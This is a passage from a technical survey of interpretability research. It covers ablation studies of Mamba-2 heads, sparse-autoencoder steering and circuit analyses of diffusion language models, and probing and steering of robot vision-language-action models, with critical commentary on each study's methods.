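Mamba-2, a 2024 successor to Mamba, groups channels into heads, with one step size Δ per head. These heads are a convenient unit to study, though they are not attention heads. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, tested whether the heads that respond most clearly to something are the ones the model relies on to process it.

One study examined the "state sink", Mamba's tendency to take unusually large steps at boundary tokens, such as newlines and the marker at the start of a text. It first selected specialist heads, whose step-size signal passes a threshold at the start marker but not at other kinds of boundary. About 5% of heads in the 2.7-billion-parameter model qualified. A second rule selected the heads with the highest activations. Each set had 254 heads, and only 13 heads were in both.

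The researchers then ablated each set and measured the increase in the model's loss, beyond the increase from ablating equally many random heads. An increase of 1 divides the typical probability of the correct token by about 2.7. They scored two kinds of token and repeated the test without the shared heads:

| Model and tokens scored | Specialists | Highest activation | Specialists, without shared heads | Highest activation, without shared heads |
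|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, first tokens of a text | 0.81 | 3.22 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3 billion, newlines | 1.76 | 8.24 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7 billion, first tokens of a text | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7 billion, newlines | 6.79 | 7.34 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

Jiang and Zhang conclude that the causal location is not unique. In every row, removing the second set does at least as much damage as removing the specialists, and at least one set still matters after they remove the shared heads. A researcher who used only one rule would have missed heads that the model needs.

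However, the last row is the only one where both sets still matter without the shared heads. If the two sets were interchangeable, removing either one should do little harm, because the other could take over, but here it does a lot of harm. The sets may therefore be incomplete parts of one larger mechanism, which would support the paper's warning about single measurements better than its claim that there are several possible locations.

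The signal that identifies the specialist heads is also a poor guide to how they affect the output. Disturbing the input-dependent part of Δ changed the loss by at most 0.16, while suppressing the output of the same heads raised it by 1.5 to 7.3. The intervention on Δ was fairly mild, since it left Mamba-2's learned default step size in place, but the difference is still large.

The specialist heads matter for behaviour. The 2.7-billion-parameter model found a fact hidden in a text of 1,024 tokens in all 30 trials, but failed in all 30 when these heads were ablated. Ablating the same number of random heads did no harm, and neither did ablating the same number of other heads with large step-size signals, so the result isn't simply due to removing very active heads.

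In the original Mamba, where every channel has its own Δ, the selected channels explained the effect on the first tokens of a text much better than in Mamba-2. Jiang and Zhang suspect that the difference arises because channels in Mamba-2 share Δ. Grouping the original model's channels at random did not reproduce Mamba-2's pattern, so larger units alone are probably not the cause. But the two versions also differ in other ways, including their training data, and the experiment could not separate the effects of those differences from the effect of sharing Δ.

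They recommend selecting components by a second rule and ablating the parts of the two sets that don't overlap, which takes only two extra runs. They would like researchers to re-examine earlier work this way, including Sharma and colleagues' study of facts and the hidden attention patterns. Both predate Mamba-2, so a problem caused by shared step sizes shouldn't affect their original results. They may still be worth checking, because when Jiang and Zhang repeated the hidden-fact test on the original Mamba, ablating very active channels that were not specialists also reduced its success to zero.

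## First studies of diffusion language models

Mamba and transformers such as GPT-2 are autoregressive, which means they generate text from left to right and predict each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion language model instead starts from a row of placeholder tokens called masks and fills them in over many steps, in almost any order. Most of these models are still transformers, with attention heads, MLPs and a residual stream, so researchers can run most of their existing tools on them. The results are harder to interpret because the model's input changes as it generates text.

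### Writing by filling in masks

During training, the developers draw a mask rate t between 0 and 1 for each text and mask each token with probability t. The model learns to predict the masked tokens from the visible ones on both sides, so its attention heads can attend to later positions, unlike GPT-2's.

*Circuit Hypernetworks for Quantum-Augmented Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes the usual way of generating text:

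1. Start with a mask at every position.
2. Predict a token for every masked position at once.
3. Keep the predictions in which the model is most confident.
4. Mask the other positions again, and repeat from step 2 until no masks remain.

Suppose a model writes a four-token sentence and keeps one token per step, with □ standing for a mask:

| Step | Input | Prediction | Token kept |
|---|---|---|---|
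| 1 | □ □ □ □ | The dog the was | dog |
| 2 | □ dog □ □ | The dog was loudly | The |
| 3 | The dog □ □ | The dog barked loudly | barked |
| 4 | The dog barked □ | The dog barked loudly | loudly |

A researcher who wants "the activation at the third token" in some layer has four to choose from, one for each denoising step. At steps 1 to 3, the position holds a mask with different neighbours each time, and at step 4 it holds the word "barked". If the model had kept "loudly" instead of "The" at step 2, the activations at steps 3 and 4 could have been different. The activation at a finished word also keeps changing, because "dog" can attend to "barked" once that word appears. In GPT-2, the activation at "dog" depends only on "The dog" and not on later words. A patching experiment on a diffusion model therefore has to specify the denoising step and the pattern of masks, as well as the layer and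 position.

Most of the research involves two open models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. The survey *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that LLaDA-8B performs about as well as the autoregressive LLaMA-3 8B on 15 standard tasks. LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch, whereas Dream's developers started from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, an autoregressive model, and continued training with masks.

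### Autoencoders for Dream and LLaDA

An autoencoder for a diffusion model can be trained on activations at masked positions, where the model is predicting a word, or at visible ones, where it is processing context. In February 2026, Wang, Jiang and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong and Alibaba tried both in *DLM-Scope*. They trained Top-K autoencoders with about 16,000 features on the residual streams of Dream and LLaDA, at six layers of each model and six levels of sparsity, with 150 million training tokens. They did the same for Qwen-2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B as autoregressive baselines. Qwen is a close match for Dream, which was initialized from its weights, but LLaMA and LLaDA have little in common besides size and general design.

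The team reports that reconstructions get more accurate as more features are active, and that deep layers need more features than shallow ones. But its formula for explained variance gives higher values than the usual one, because it divides the error by the activations' average squared length instead of their average squared distance from the mean. For example, if the mean has a squared length of 300, the variance is 100 and the error is 20, the team's formula gives 95% instead of 80%.

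Putting the reconstructions back into the early layers of Dream and LLaDA, with few features active, lowered the loss on masked tokens. This was the most surprising result, because doing so in an autoregressive model normally makes predictions worse. The improvement was absent or much weaker in the baselines.

The autoencoder may lower the loss by discarding noise that makes prediction harder, but the team did not test this or any other cause. A perfect reconstruction would leave the loss unchanged, so a lower loss is not evidence of a more faithful one. As the team allowed more active features, the change in loss generally moved towards zero, which suggests that the improvement came from what the autoencoder left out.

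GPT-4o mini labelled each feature with a description and then predicted which new passages would activate it. Some descriptions worked well, such as "Internet of Things", which gave 93% accuracy. A feature for single-letter variables in mathematical notation scored 71%, but it was active in only four of the 14 test passages, so predicting that it was never active would also have scored 71%. The team didn't compare its scores with those for a randomised copy of either model, so it can't show how much of the features' meaning came from training.

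### Steering thirty times

To steer an autoregressive model, the team added a feature's direction to each position once as the model wrote. In the diffusion models, it repeated the addition at every denoising step. For position i and step k, the edit is

h_(i,k) ← h_(i,k) + α m_f s_(i,k) v_f

where v_f is the direction for feature f, α is the strength and m_f adjusts the scale for each sample. The switch s_(i,k) is 1 where the researchers steer and 0 elsewhere. They steered every position in Dream but only the masked positions in LLaDA. Each model wrote 30 tokens after neutral openings such as "Findings show that", and the diffusion models took 30 steps to do it.

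The steering score combines two measurements:

S = C + 0.3P

C is the increase in how strongly the text expresses the feature's concept. P is the relative fall in perplexity, so it is negative when steering makes the text less fluent. At layer 14, for example, Qwen had a C of 0.22 and a P of −0.26, which gives 0.22 − 0.078, or about 0.14.

| Steering score S | Layer 1 | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 14 | Layer 23 | Layer 27 |
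|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.15 | −0.02 |
| Dream, autoencoder trained on visible positions | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Dream, autoencoder trained on masked positions | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

Dream did better than Qwen at every layer except 14, where its autoencoder for masked positions achieved the same concept gain as Qwen's but perplexity rose by 37% instead of 26%. Wang, Jiang and colleagues say that diffusion models typically score two to ten times higher in deep layers. LLaDA's score at layer 26 is within that range, at 0.20 against LLaMA's 0.04. Dream's best score at layer 23 is below it, at only 1.6 times Qwen's, and the ratio at layer 27 is not meaningful because Qwen's score is negative.

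Fluency accounts for some of the largest gaps in score. At layer 1, LLaMA scored −2.29 and LLaDA 0.13, although their concept gains were 0.08 and about 0.14. The formula implies that steering made LLaMA's perplexity roughly nine times higher. Dream's best score, at layer 27, comes partly from an 18% fall in perplexity. That could mean the text became more fluent, but repetitive text can also have low perplexity. The best concept gains are much closer than the best scores, at 0.35 for Dream and 0.28 for Qwen.

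### What the higher scores show

When Dream generates thirty new tokens in thirty steps, it receives 900 separate additions at the new positions, compared with about 30 for Qwen. Dream recomputes its activations from the tokens at every step, so earlier additions affect later steps only through the tokens it has kept, and the push is not thirty times stronger. The repeated additions do give Dream many chances to produce a word related to the concept, and once it keeps one, that word can influence the text on both sides.

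The team matched the length of the text and the range of α, but not the number of interventions. Its tests with 10, 30 and 50 denoising steps don't isolate the effect of that number, because they changed both how the model generated the text and how often the researchers steered it. In the published example, the concept was most repetitive with 10 steps and faintest with 50. This counts against the idea that more steps always mean stronger steering, but it is only one example. A better test would keep 30 denoising steps and steer at one, five or all of them.

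If the aim is only to control a model, the original comparison is reasonable, because diffusion models run in many steps and the team lists the same evaluation time, 13 minutes per autoencoder, for Qwen and for Dream at 30 steps. The higher scores are evidence that this procedure can control Dream and LLaDA well, but not that the diffusion models represent concepts more cleanly or that their autoencoders found better features.

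Later work suggests that many of the thirty interventions were wasted. Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, trained autoencoders on four diffusion models and tracked when features for topic, sentiment and style became active. In MDLM, a small model with 124 million parameters, the topic features reached half their final strength after 2% of the steps and the sentiment features after 23%. In Dream, the features grew only in the last quarter of the steps. If Dream were steered equally at every step, most of the interventions would therefore come before these features had begun to form.

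They instead divided the steps into blocks and made the push in each block proportional to the share of the feature's growth that happened there. A simplified case shows why this can help. Suppose the damage to the text grows with the square of the push and only one step in four affects the concept. A push of 1 at all four steps does 4 units of damage and has an effect of 1. A push of 2 at the responsive step alone does the same damage but has an effect of 2. Zhou and colleagues report that their schedule balanced control and quality better than constant steering across seven tasks and all four models. Their results support DLM-Scope's claim that autoencoder features can steer diffusion models, but not its policy of steering equally at every step.

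DLM-Scope also doesn't compare its steering with simpler methods on the same diffusion models. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) had already extracted a refusal direction from one pass over contrasting prompts and applied it throughout denoising, without an autoencoder. Another obvious baseline is writing the request into the prompt. In ordinary language models, *Steering LLMs?* (2026) found that better labels made autoencoder steering much more effective, but the steering still didn't quite match prompting.

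### Decoding order and instruction tuning

Wang, Jiang and colleagues also used the features to study the order in which Dream fills in its masks. They tested it on 800 school mathematics problems from the benchmark GSM8K, with Dream filling in one token at each of 128 steps. It solved 8% of the problems when it filled positions in random order. It solved 56% when it started where its top prediction had the biggest lead over its second, and 59% when it started where its predictions had the lowest entropy, or least uncertainty.

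The team measured how much the most active features at each position overlapped between consecutive steps. With random order, the features changed little. With the two better orders, they changed more at masked positions early on and then settled, but features in deep layers kept changing after the model had fixed a word. The single most active feature was mostly stable under all three orders.

The team conjectures that these patterns could help people design better decoding orders. But the correlation is weak evidence because it rests on only three orders. The random order also produced different and mostly wrong answers, so the features may have differed because the text did. Revealing the tokens of one fixed answer in different orders would show whether the order or the text caused the difference.

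In another test, the team used autoencoders trained on the base version of Dream in the instruction-tuned version. From layer 1 to layer 23, they changed the loss almost exactly as much as autoencoders trained on the tuned version. At layer 27, they raised the loss noticeably more, especially while the model was following instructions. The similar losses at the earlier layers show that the base model's autoencoders still reconstruct the information the tuned model uses, but not that each feature kept its meaning. Steering also scored highest at layer 27, so the autoencoders that work best for steering the base model may be the least safe to reuse in the tuned model.

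### First with autoencoders

The steering experiments in DLM-Scope are causal, but they show what happens when researchers add a feature, not how the model normally uses it. The paper doesn't include a circuit analysis of how one feature activates another or which attention heads carry information from a visible word to a masked one.

The paper describes DLM-Scope as "the first SAE-based interpretability framework for DLMs". Other researchers had already studied the internals of these models without SAEs. In October 2025, *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* claimed to be the first empirical analysis of attention sinks in these models. Attention sinks are tokens that attract a large share of attention. The paper found that the sinks often move from step to step and that the models still work well when researchers block attention to the sinks. The study of refusal followed in December.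 In January 2026, *Revealing the Attention Floating Mechanism in Masked Diffusion Models* described how attention shifts across layers and steps.

None of these studies used an autoencoder. Zhou and colleagues did train one, but they call DLM-Scope concurrent work, so the narrow claim seems correct. However, DLM-Scope cites none of the earlier studies, and a reader could easily think that nobody had studied the internals of a diffusion language model before.

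The most important omission is probably *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, January 2026), which came closer to circuits. It compared Qwen2.5 with Dream, and LLaMA-2 with its diffusion version, DiffuLLaMA. It used a form of edge attribution patching to find the 1,000 most important edges in each model on four tasks. The table gives the approximate number of edges each pair shares, calculated from the published overlap scores, and the average layer of the important components, weighted by importance.

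| Task | Edges shared by Qwen and Dream | Average layer, Qwen → Dream | Edges shared by LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA | Average layer, LLaMA-2 → DiffuLLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 320 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 160 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Choosing a later year | 450 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 100 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Reaching a target number by arithmetic | 16 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 60 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Filling a gap in a text | 370 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 35 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

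Kong and colleagues conclude that diffusion training preserves more of the original model's computation when the earlier text is enough to find the answer, and reorganises it when the answer depends on the whole sequence. The change in layers supports this well, since the important components moved sharply towards the input on the last two tasks in both pairs of models. The evidence from shared edges is less clear, because Qwen and Dream share more edges for filling a gap than for indirect object identification, the task that is supposed to show preservation.

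Kong and colleagues also tested some edges by ablation. Removing the edges that Qwen and Dream share lowered accuracy on indirect object identification to 28.1%, while removing the same number of unshared edges left it at 92.4%. The study covers only prompts that both models in a pair answered correctly, about a fifth of the prompts for the arithmetic task. They stress that their sets of edges are not complete circuits.

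Dream may have inherited some of its behaviour from Qwen, so findings about Dream may not generalise to other diffusion models. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) found that skipping layers harms Dream much as it harms Qwen2.5, while LLaDA has a different internal pattern. A result that holds for both Dream and LLaDA, like the falling loss in early layers, is therefore better evidence about diffusion models than one found in Dream alone.

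### An induction circuit that works in both directions

Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, identified a circuit by training small diffusion models and matching autoregressive ones. The models had one to three layers of attention and no MLPs. Each test text repeated a sequence of random tokens, with a mask in one copy. If one copy contains X A Y and the other X □ Y, the model has to find A:

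1. In the first layer, a previous-token head writes information about X at the mask, and a next-token head writes information about Y. The same heads do this at A in the other copy.
2. In the second layer, induction heads match the information at the mask with the information at A, and attend to A.
3. These heads copy A to the masked position, which raises its logit.

An ordinary induction head's attention can depend on the current token. In this circuit the current token is always a mask, and every mask starts from the same vector, so the heads depend on the information the first layer adds about the mask's neighbours. The circuit works equally well whether the complete copy comes before or after the mask.

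Catruna and Radoi found that the repetition raised the log probability of the correct token by 3.5 to 4.9 in six models. Ablating either the main previous-token head or the main next-token head reduced this gain by about 1.6 to 3.3. When the left neighbour pointed to one answer and the right neighbour to another, the models gave the two answers nearly equal probability, and ablating one of the heads shifted the prediction towards the answer the other head supported.

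This study also includes a matched comparison, which DLM-Scope's steering test lacks. With context visible on both sides of the mask, the two-layer diffusion model scored 4.39, compared with 3.46 for the autoregressive model. When the researchers hid the nearby tokens on the right, the diffusion model's score fell to 2.23. Its advantage therefore came from access to more of the text, not from a better mechanism for using the text on the left.

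The models had also learned to estimate how much of the text was still masked, although the input did not include this figure. After the first attention layer, a linear probe at a single position recovered most of the variation in the mask rate (R² of 0.82 to 0.91). When the researchers patched the probe's direction from a heavily masked text into a lightly masked one, the model became less certain of its prediction, as it normally does when more tokens are missing. On average, the patch reproduced about 40% of the difference, while a random direction of the same size had little effect. An activation can therefore depend on masks far away in the text, even when the nearby words stay the same.

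Catruna and Radoi give much stronger causal evidence for a mechanism than DLM-Scope does, but their evidence comes from tiny models and random tokens. They do not show that LLaDA or Dream uses the same circuit on ordinary text.

### When and where a fact appears

Several teams have looked for where large diffusion language models recall facts. They mostly use causal tracing, a form of activation patching that corrupts the subject of a fact until the model loses the answer, then restores activations to see which ones bring it back. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) located recall in the same two places in autoregressive and diffusion models: early-to-middle MLPs at the last token of the subject, and later attention layers at the position of the answer. The peak effects were weaker in diffusion models, which suggests that recall is spread over more of the network.

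*TimeROME-DLM* (2026) added the denoising step to the search. It reports that facts become recoverable at particular steps in the middle of generation, and that the residual stream, rather than a single early MLP, carries them. In October, *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) again found that early MLPs are important in LLaDA. It also found that the information these MLPs read comes from attention in the first layer, and it replicated the findings on Dream.

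The disagreement about MLPs may come from the experiments rather than the models. *TimeROME-DLM* corrupts the subject with random noise at every step and lets the model keep choosing its own tokens, so the corrupted run can drift towards a different text. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* replaces words with masks, which appeared throughout the model's training. Running both kinds of corruption on the same facts and models would show how much the choice of corruption affects the results.

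A method that takes less compute can help researchers decide which of these experiments to run. In *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, Aswal and Hudelot (2026) score each prompt token at a chosen layer and step by averaging gradients between a run with the prompt masked and a run with it visible. They tested a small diffusion model that answers whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences and says "yes" too often. They asked whether the model uses the prompt at different depths when it answers "yes" and when it answers "no". The scores centred just above layer 7 of 24 for both answers, but the model was confident in "yes" from the first step and only barely favoured "no". Because the scores are post-hoc explanations, Aswal and Hudelot recommend using them to rule out hypotheses before a causal test, not to replace the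 test.

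## First studies of robot control models

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, controls a robot. Its inputs are camera images, a written instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" and usually the robot's state, such as its joint angles. Its outputs are motor commands. Developers normally start with a vision-language model and train it further to imitate recorded robot movements. Most of the network is therefore still a transformer, and the main difference is the output.

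Some VLAs output movements as tokens. OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, divides each component of a movement into 256 bins and predicts seven tokens: three for the change in position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. If a component ranges from −1 to 1, each bin covers about 0.008. Other VLAs have a separate action module, often called an action expert, that produces continuous numbers instead of tokens. In π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, this module starts from random numbers and refines them over ten steps into a sequence of 50 movements. This method is called flow matching and is closely related to diffusion.

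### Measuring an effect on movement

The circuit studies of GPT-2 small measured how much an intervention changed the difference between the logits of two names. A flow-matching model has no logits for its movements, so this measure can't be used on it. Models that output action tokens do have logits, but neighbouring bins stand for almost the same movement, so a change in the top token may not matter. Tasks also often have no single right answer, since a robot can pick up a cup in many ways.

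*The Hitchhiker’s Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models* lists seven properties of language models that interpretability tools rely on, including a single unembedding matrix, one forward pass per output and a target token that researchers can verify. A vision-language-action model (VLA) lacks two to six of these properties, depending on its design. The tools still return plausible numbers for a VLA, but the numbers no longer mean the same thing. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues also warn that findings from language models do not transfer trivially to VLAs.

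Researchers have therefore used other measures:

| Measure | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | How far the gripper moves | Whether the movement helps with the task |
| Direction | Whether a movement points more towards one recorded path or another | Where the arm ends up |
| Task success | How often the robot completes the task | Why it fails |
| Flow-matching loss | The predicted movement and the one in a demonstration | Other movements that would also work |

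A robot's actions also change what it sees next. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out that the same change in an action can have different effects in different states. Lowering the gripper by two centimetres might do nothing over an empty table but knock over a bottle elsewhere. A measurement on one recorded image can't show these effects, so the most convincing tests let the altered model control the robot for a whole episode.

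### Writing a task into the model

*Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) describes 66 linear probes, two for each of OpenVLA's 33 hidden layers. In each pair, one probe predicts relations between objects, such as whether a bowl is on a plate, and the other predicts the state of the action, such as whether the robot has grasped something. Later studies use probes to monitor π0.5. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) uses them while the robot is running. In *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yang and Mokalla found that the confidence of a probe for movement direction was the strongest sign of failure among those they tried.

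Li (2025), in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, went further and changed the activations. Li tested π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm moves household objects. Li ran the model on 20 demonstrations of a task and averaged each layer's activations at the instruction's tokens. Li then replaced the instruction with blank spaces and added these averages, which the paper calls the text latent, to the residual stream. On LIBERO's three standard sets of tasks, adding the text latent raised the success rate with the blank instruction from 16–28% to 81–94%, compared with 95–98% for the original instruction.

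Li also combined two tasks. If T₁ and T₂ are their text latents and α rises from 0 to 1 during the episode, the edit simplifies to

h ← h + (1 − 2α)(T₁ − T₂)

The edit pushes the model towards the first task at the start, does nothing halfway through, and pushes it towards the second task at the end. π0 could put cream cheese in a bowl and put a bowl on a cabinet, but failed to put the cream cheese on the cabinet. On 20 new combinations of this kind, blending raised success from 9% to 83%. This is good evidence that the model had learned the parts of these tasks separately and that its instruction tokens can select them. Li also found that VLAs tended to reach for where an object had been in the demonstrations, even when it was somewhere else.

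### Steering with individual neurons

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for concepts in MLP neurons. They chose neurons over sparse autoencoders because open robot datasets are small and reading neurons needs no extra data. An MLP's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one for each neuron:

MLP(x) = a₁(x) w₁ + a₂(x) w₂ + … + a_m(x) w_m

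Here a_i is the activation of neuron i and w_i is its value vector, which is the same for every input. Applying the logit lens to w_i instead of an activation gives the tokens that the neuron makes more likely. One neuron in PaliGemma, the vision-language model that π0 is built on, promotes "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys".

The team sampled ten value vectors from each layer of PaliGemma and of the VLA built on it, and counted a vector as having a pattern if at least four of its top 30 tokens had something in common. A similar share of vectors had patterns in both models, so robot training had left much of the earlier organisation in place, even though the VLA outputs only actions. Action tokens appeared among the top tokens in every layer and were most common in the last. The team estimates that training rewired less than 25% of the neurons to predict actions.

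To test whether these concepts affect movement, Häon and colleagues grouped neurons with related top tokens, such as words for "fast", and fixed their activations at a chosen value α. If a neuron's activation is normally 0.5 and α is 10, the edit adds 9.5 times the neuron's value vector to the residual stream.

In simulation, they steered OpenVLA on ten long LIBERO tasks, with ten runs per task for each setting. Steering the "fast" neurons moved the gripper 28% farther on average than steering the "slow" neurons, and 149% farther in the best setting. The team calls the effect consistent and reports that all ten matched comparisons were statistically significant. But the standardised effect sizes run from −0.09 to 1.42, so in at least one comparison steering the "slow" neurons moved the gripper slightly farther. In another test, steering the "up" neurons in the early layers had almost no effect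 (average displacement 0.007), while steering them in only the late layers (0.086) worked nearly as well as steering them in all layers (0.098).

The team also steered π0-FAST, a version of π0 that uses action tokens, on a UR5 robot arm. The model could not control this arm without further training, so the researchers fine-tuned it on 75 recordings of the arm lifting a toy penguin to different heights and 120 of it moving a toy seal at different speeds. The instructions did not mention height or speed. Over ten runs of each variant, steering the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths, and steering the "slow" neurons produced the smallest movements. Steering the "high", "fast" or random neurons had little effect. Adding a word such as "low" to the instruction had less effect than steering.

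The comparison with random neurons strengthens these results, but the speed result is weaker than it seems. To compare the variants on the same images, the team computed every variant's movement at each step but executed only the unsteered one. The experiment therefore shows that steering shrank the predicted movements, but it doesn't show whether a slowed robot would still deliver the seal. Häon and colleagues warn that a group of neurons can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck".

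### Replaying one task in another scene

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) is a much larger study of five VLAs: π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT (a version of OpenVLA with continuous outputs), X-VLA, SmolVLA and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5. A sixth model, ACT, takes no instructions and serves as a control. The paper was first posted in March 2026 and has been revised several times. The November 2026 revision reports more than 420,000 episodes.

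In the main experiment, the researchers recorded the activations of π0.5's action expert during task A, then inserted them while the model was processing the scene for task B. They compared each movement with the recorded movements for both tasks. For example, if task A required moving right, (1, 0), and task B required moving forward, (0, 1), a movement of (0.9, 0.1) would count as following A. The robot followed task A in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. With random directions of the same size, the figure was 45.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

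The results depend heavily on the measure used. In an earlier workshop abstract, Grant and colleagues reported that transferring activations between tasks failed in every one of more than 528 pairs. Both results can be true, because the robot may follow the path for task A without completing any task in task B's scene. Comparing whole paths instead of single movements gave a third figure, 87% of 338 episodes.

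Grant and colleagues conclude that π0.5 has learned movements tied to fixed coordinates. They tested this on a physical UR10e arm by moving the object 10–15 cm before replaying the activations. In all 50 trials, the gripper closed at the old position and grasped the wrong block or nothing.

This experiment provides only limited evidence for the conclusion. The main simulations inserted the activations into the last two of the expert's 18 layers, from which the model computes its movements. If the robot tests did the same, inserting the activations was close to replaying the recorded movements, and the robot would miss a displaced object whatever the model had learned. Fine-tuned VLAs also fail when someone moves an object and nobody edits their activations, which is better evidence. Li's observation that they reach for an object's old position also supports the conclusion.

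The result also varies by model. The share of movements that followed the inserted task was 78% for OpenVLA-OFT, 53% for X-VLA, 52% for SmolVLA and 7% for GR00T. These figures come from different measures, so they don't reliably rank the models, and they give no reason to treat π0.5 as typical.

### How much the instruction matters

The workshop abstract claimed that "vision completely dominates language" and reported that π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT succeeded about as often without an instruction as with the right one. A linear probe on π0.5 could still distinguish kinds of instruction with 99.3% accuracy, so the researchers concluded that the model read the instruction but didn't use it.

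The revised paper no longer supports such a strong claim. When the researchers removed π0.5's instruction, success fell from about 90% to 5.8% on tasks that share one scene, from 92% to 31.6% on tasks with different objects, and from 88% to 55% on tasks with different layouts. The robot may be able to infer its task from a distinctive set of objects, but not from a scene that several tasks share. The revision therefore says that four of the five models rely less on the instruction than on the image when the scene alone identifies the goal. The abstract's result presumably depended on the tasks or on other details of the test.

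The revision also contains a more direct test of where the instruction has its effect. The researchers replaced the instruction with filler words and tried to restore the goal by editing π0.5's vision-language part:

| π0.5 on ten tasks in a shared scene | Successes in 150 episodes |
|---|---|
| True instruction | 139 |
| Filler words | 12 |
| Filler, with activations from the true instruction | 137 |
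| Filler, with one direction added at layer 2 | 113 |
| Filler, with a random direction of the same size | 6 |
| Filler, with another task's direction | 2 |

Editing the vision-language part also restored the goal in SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T, though SmolVLA needed a separate edit at each token position. The edit did not work in OpenVLA-OFT, which processes images and text in a single transformer. The results are strong evidence that in π0.5 the instruction selects the goal early in the vision-language part. They don't show whether the edit could override a competing instruction, because the researchers always used filler instead.

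### Averaging over tokens

Grant and colleagues studied five VLAs, and their finding about averaging activations over tokens is narrower than later work suggests. That work cites the study as showing that averaging destroys information the robot needs.

The researchers used sparse autoencoders both to reconstruct each token's activation separately and to reconstruct the average activation, which they then substituted at every position. In an action expert whose 50 positions correspond to 50 successive movements, averaging can erase the difference between reaching for a cup and letting go of it.

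| Model and the part tested | Success without an autoencoder | Separate tokens | Averaged tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, action expert | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, transformer | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| X-VLA, transformer | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| SmolVLA, action expert | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T, action module | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |

Averaging tokens ruined the performance of two models, made almost no difference to two others, and harmed X-VLA less than reconstructing each token separately did. The effect of averaging also depends on which information the test requires. When the researchers used an autoencoder to steer X-VLA's language part towards a goal, the model succeeded in 54 of 90 episodes with separate tokens and in 2 with averaged tokens. So a model that still works when tokens are averaged where it generates movements may fail when they are averaged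 where it processes the instruction.

Accurate reconstruction did not guarantee task success either. In the original OpenVLA, autoencoders explained 87–96% of the variation in the activations, yet inserting their reconstructions reduced task success to 0% at every layer except the last. The researchers attribute this to the action tokens, because a small error can move the output into another bin and affect the tokens that follow.

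### Where the instruction affects the action module

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (October 2026), Wulff and Cangelosi studied how different changes to an instruction's wording affect the action modules of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They used 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of ten LIBERO tasks. For each moment, they replaced a word in the instruction with a synonym or a more general term (such as "fruit" for "apple"), reversed a direction, named an object that was not in the scene, or deleted the instruction.

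Their measure was the flow-matching loss. During training, the model receives a mixture of noise x₀ and the demonstrated movement x₁, and predicts the difference between them:

loss = |predicted difference − (x₁ − x₀)|²

If one component of the noise is 0.2 and the demonstrated value is 1.0, the correct difference is 0.8, and a prediction of 0.5 contributes a squared error of 0.09. The researchers used attribution patching to estimate how the loss would change if they restored each attention layer's output to its value in the original run. They then checked selected layers by activation patching.

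Reversing directions had the largest estimated effects in the early layers of both models, especially layer 1 of π0.5 and layers 3, 5 and 7 of GR00T. Naming an absent object had surprisingly little effect, and in GR00T the effect was almost the same as that of a synonym. π0.5 was slightly more sensitive to verbs, and GR00T to nouns. The effects in GR00T were concentrated in the first ten or so layers and alternated from layer to layer. Its action module reads the language tokens only in every fourth layer, which may explain part of this pattern. In π0.5, the effects appeared in the earliest layers, around layer 6, and again after layer 12.

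The layer results are much more reliable for GR00T than for π0.5. Attribution patching estimates correlated with activation patching results at 0.946 in GR00T but only 0.089 in π0.5. For reversed directions at four layers of π0.5, attribution patching predicted a change near or slightly above zero, while activation patching found a clearly negative change. By the paper's formula, a negative value means that restoring the original activation reduced the error, as one would expect if the layer carried information about direction. Wulff and Cangelosi instead suggest that negative estimates in the last layers reflect self-repair, which seems to reverse the meaning of the sign.

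The researchers also measured how much the overall pattern of activations changed. In GR00T, reversing directions changed the output a lot but barely changed this pattern. Comparing activations alone would have missed one of the strongest effects in the study.

None of these results shows that either model understands an instruction. The loss compares the prediction with the original demonstration even when the instruction has changed, so a model that correctly obeyed "right" after the researchers had replaced "left" would get a high error. Wulff and Cangelosi acknowledge this and recommend running whole episodes. They could reverse directions only in instructions that contained one, so the large effect of directions may come partly from the tasks that mention them.

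### Three claims to be first

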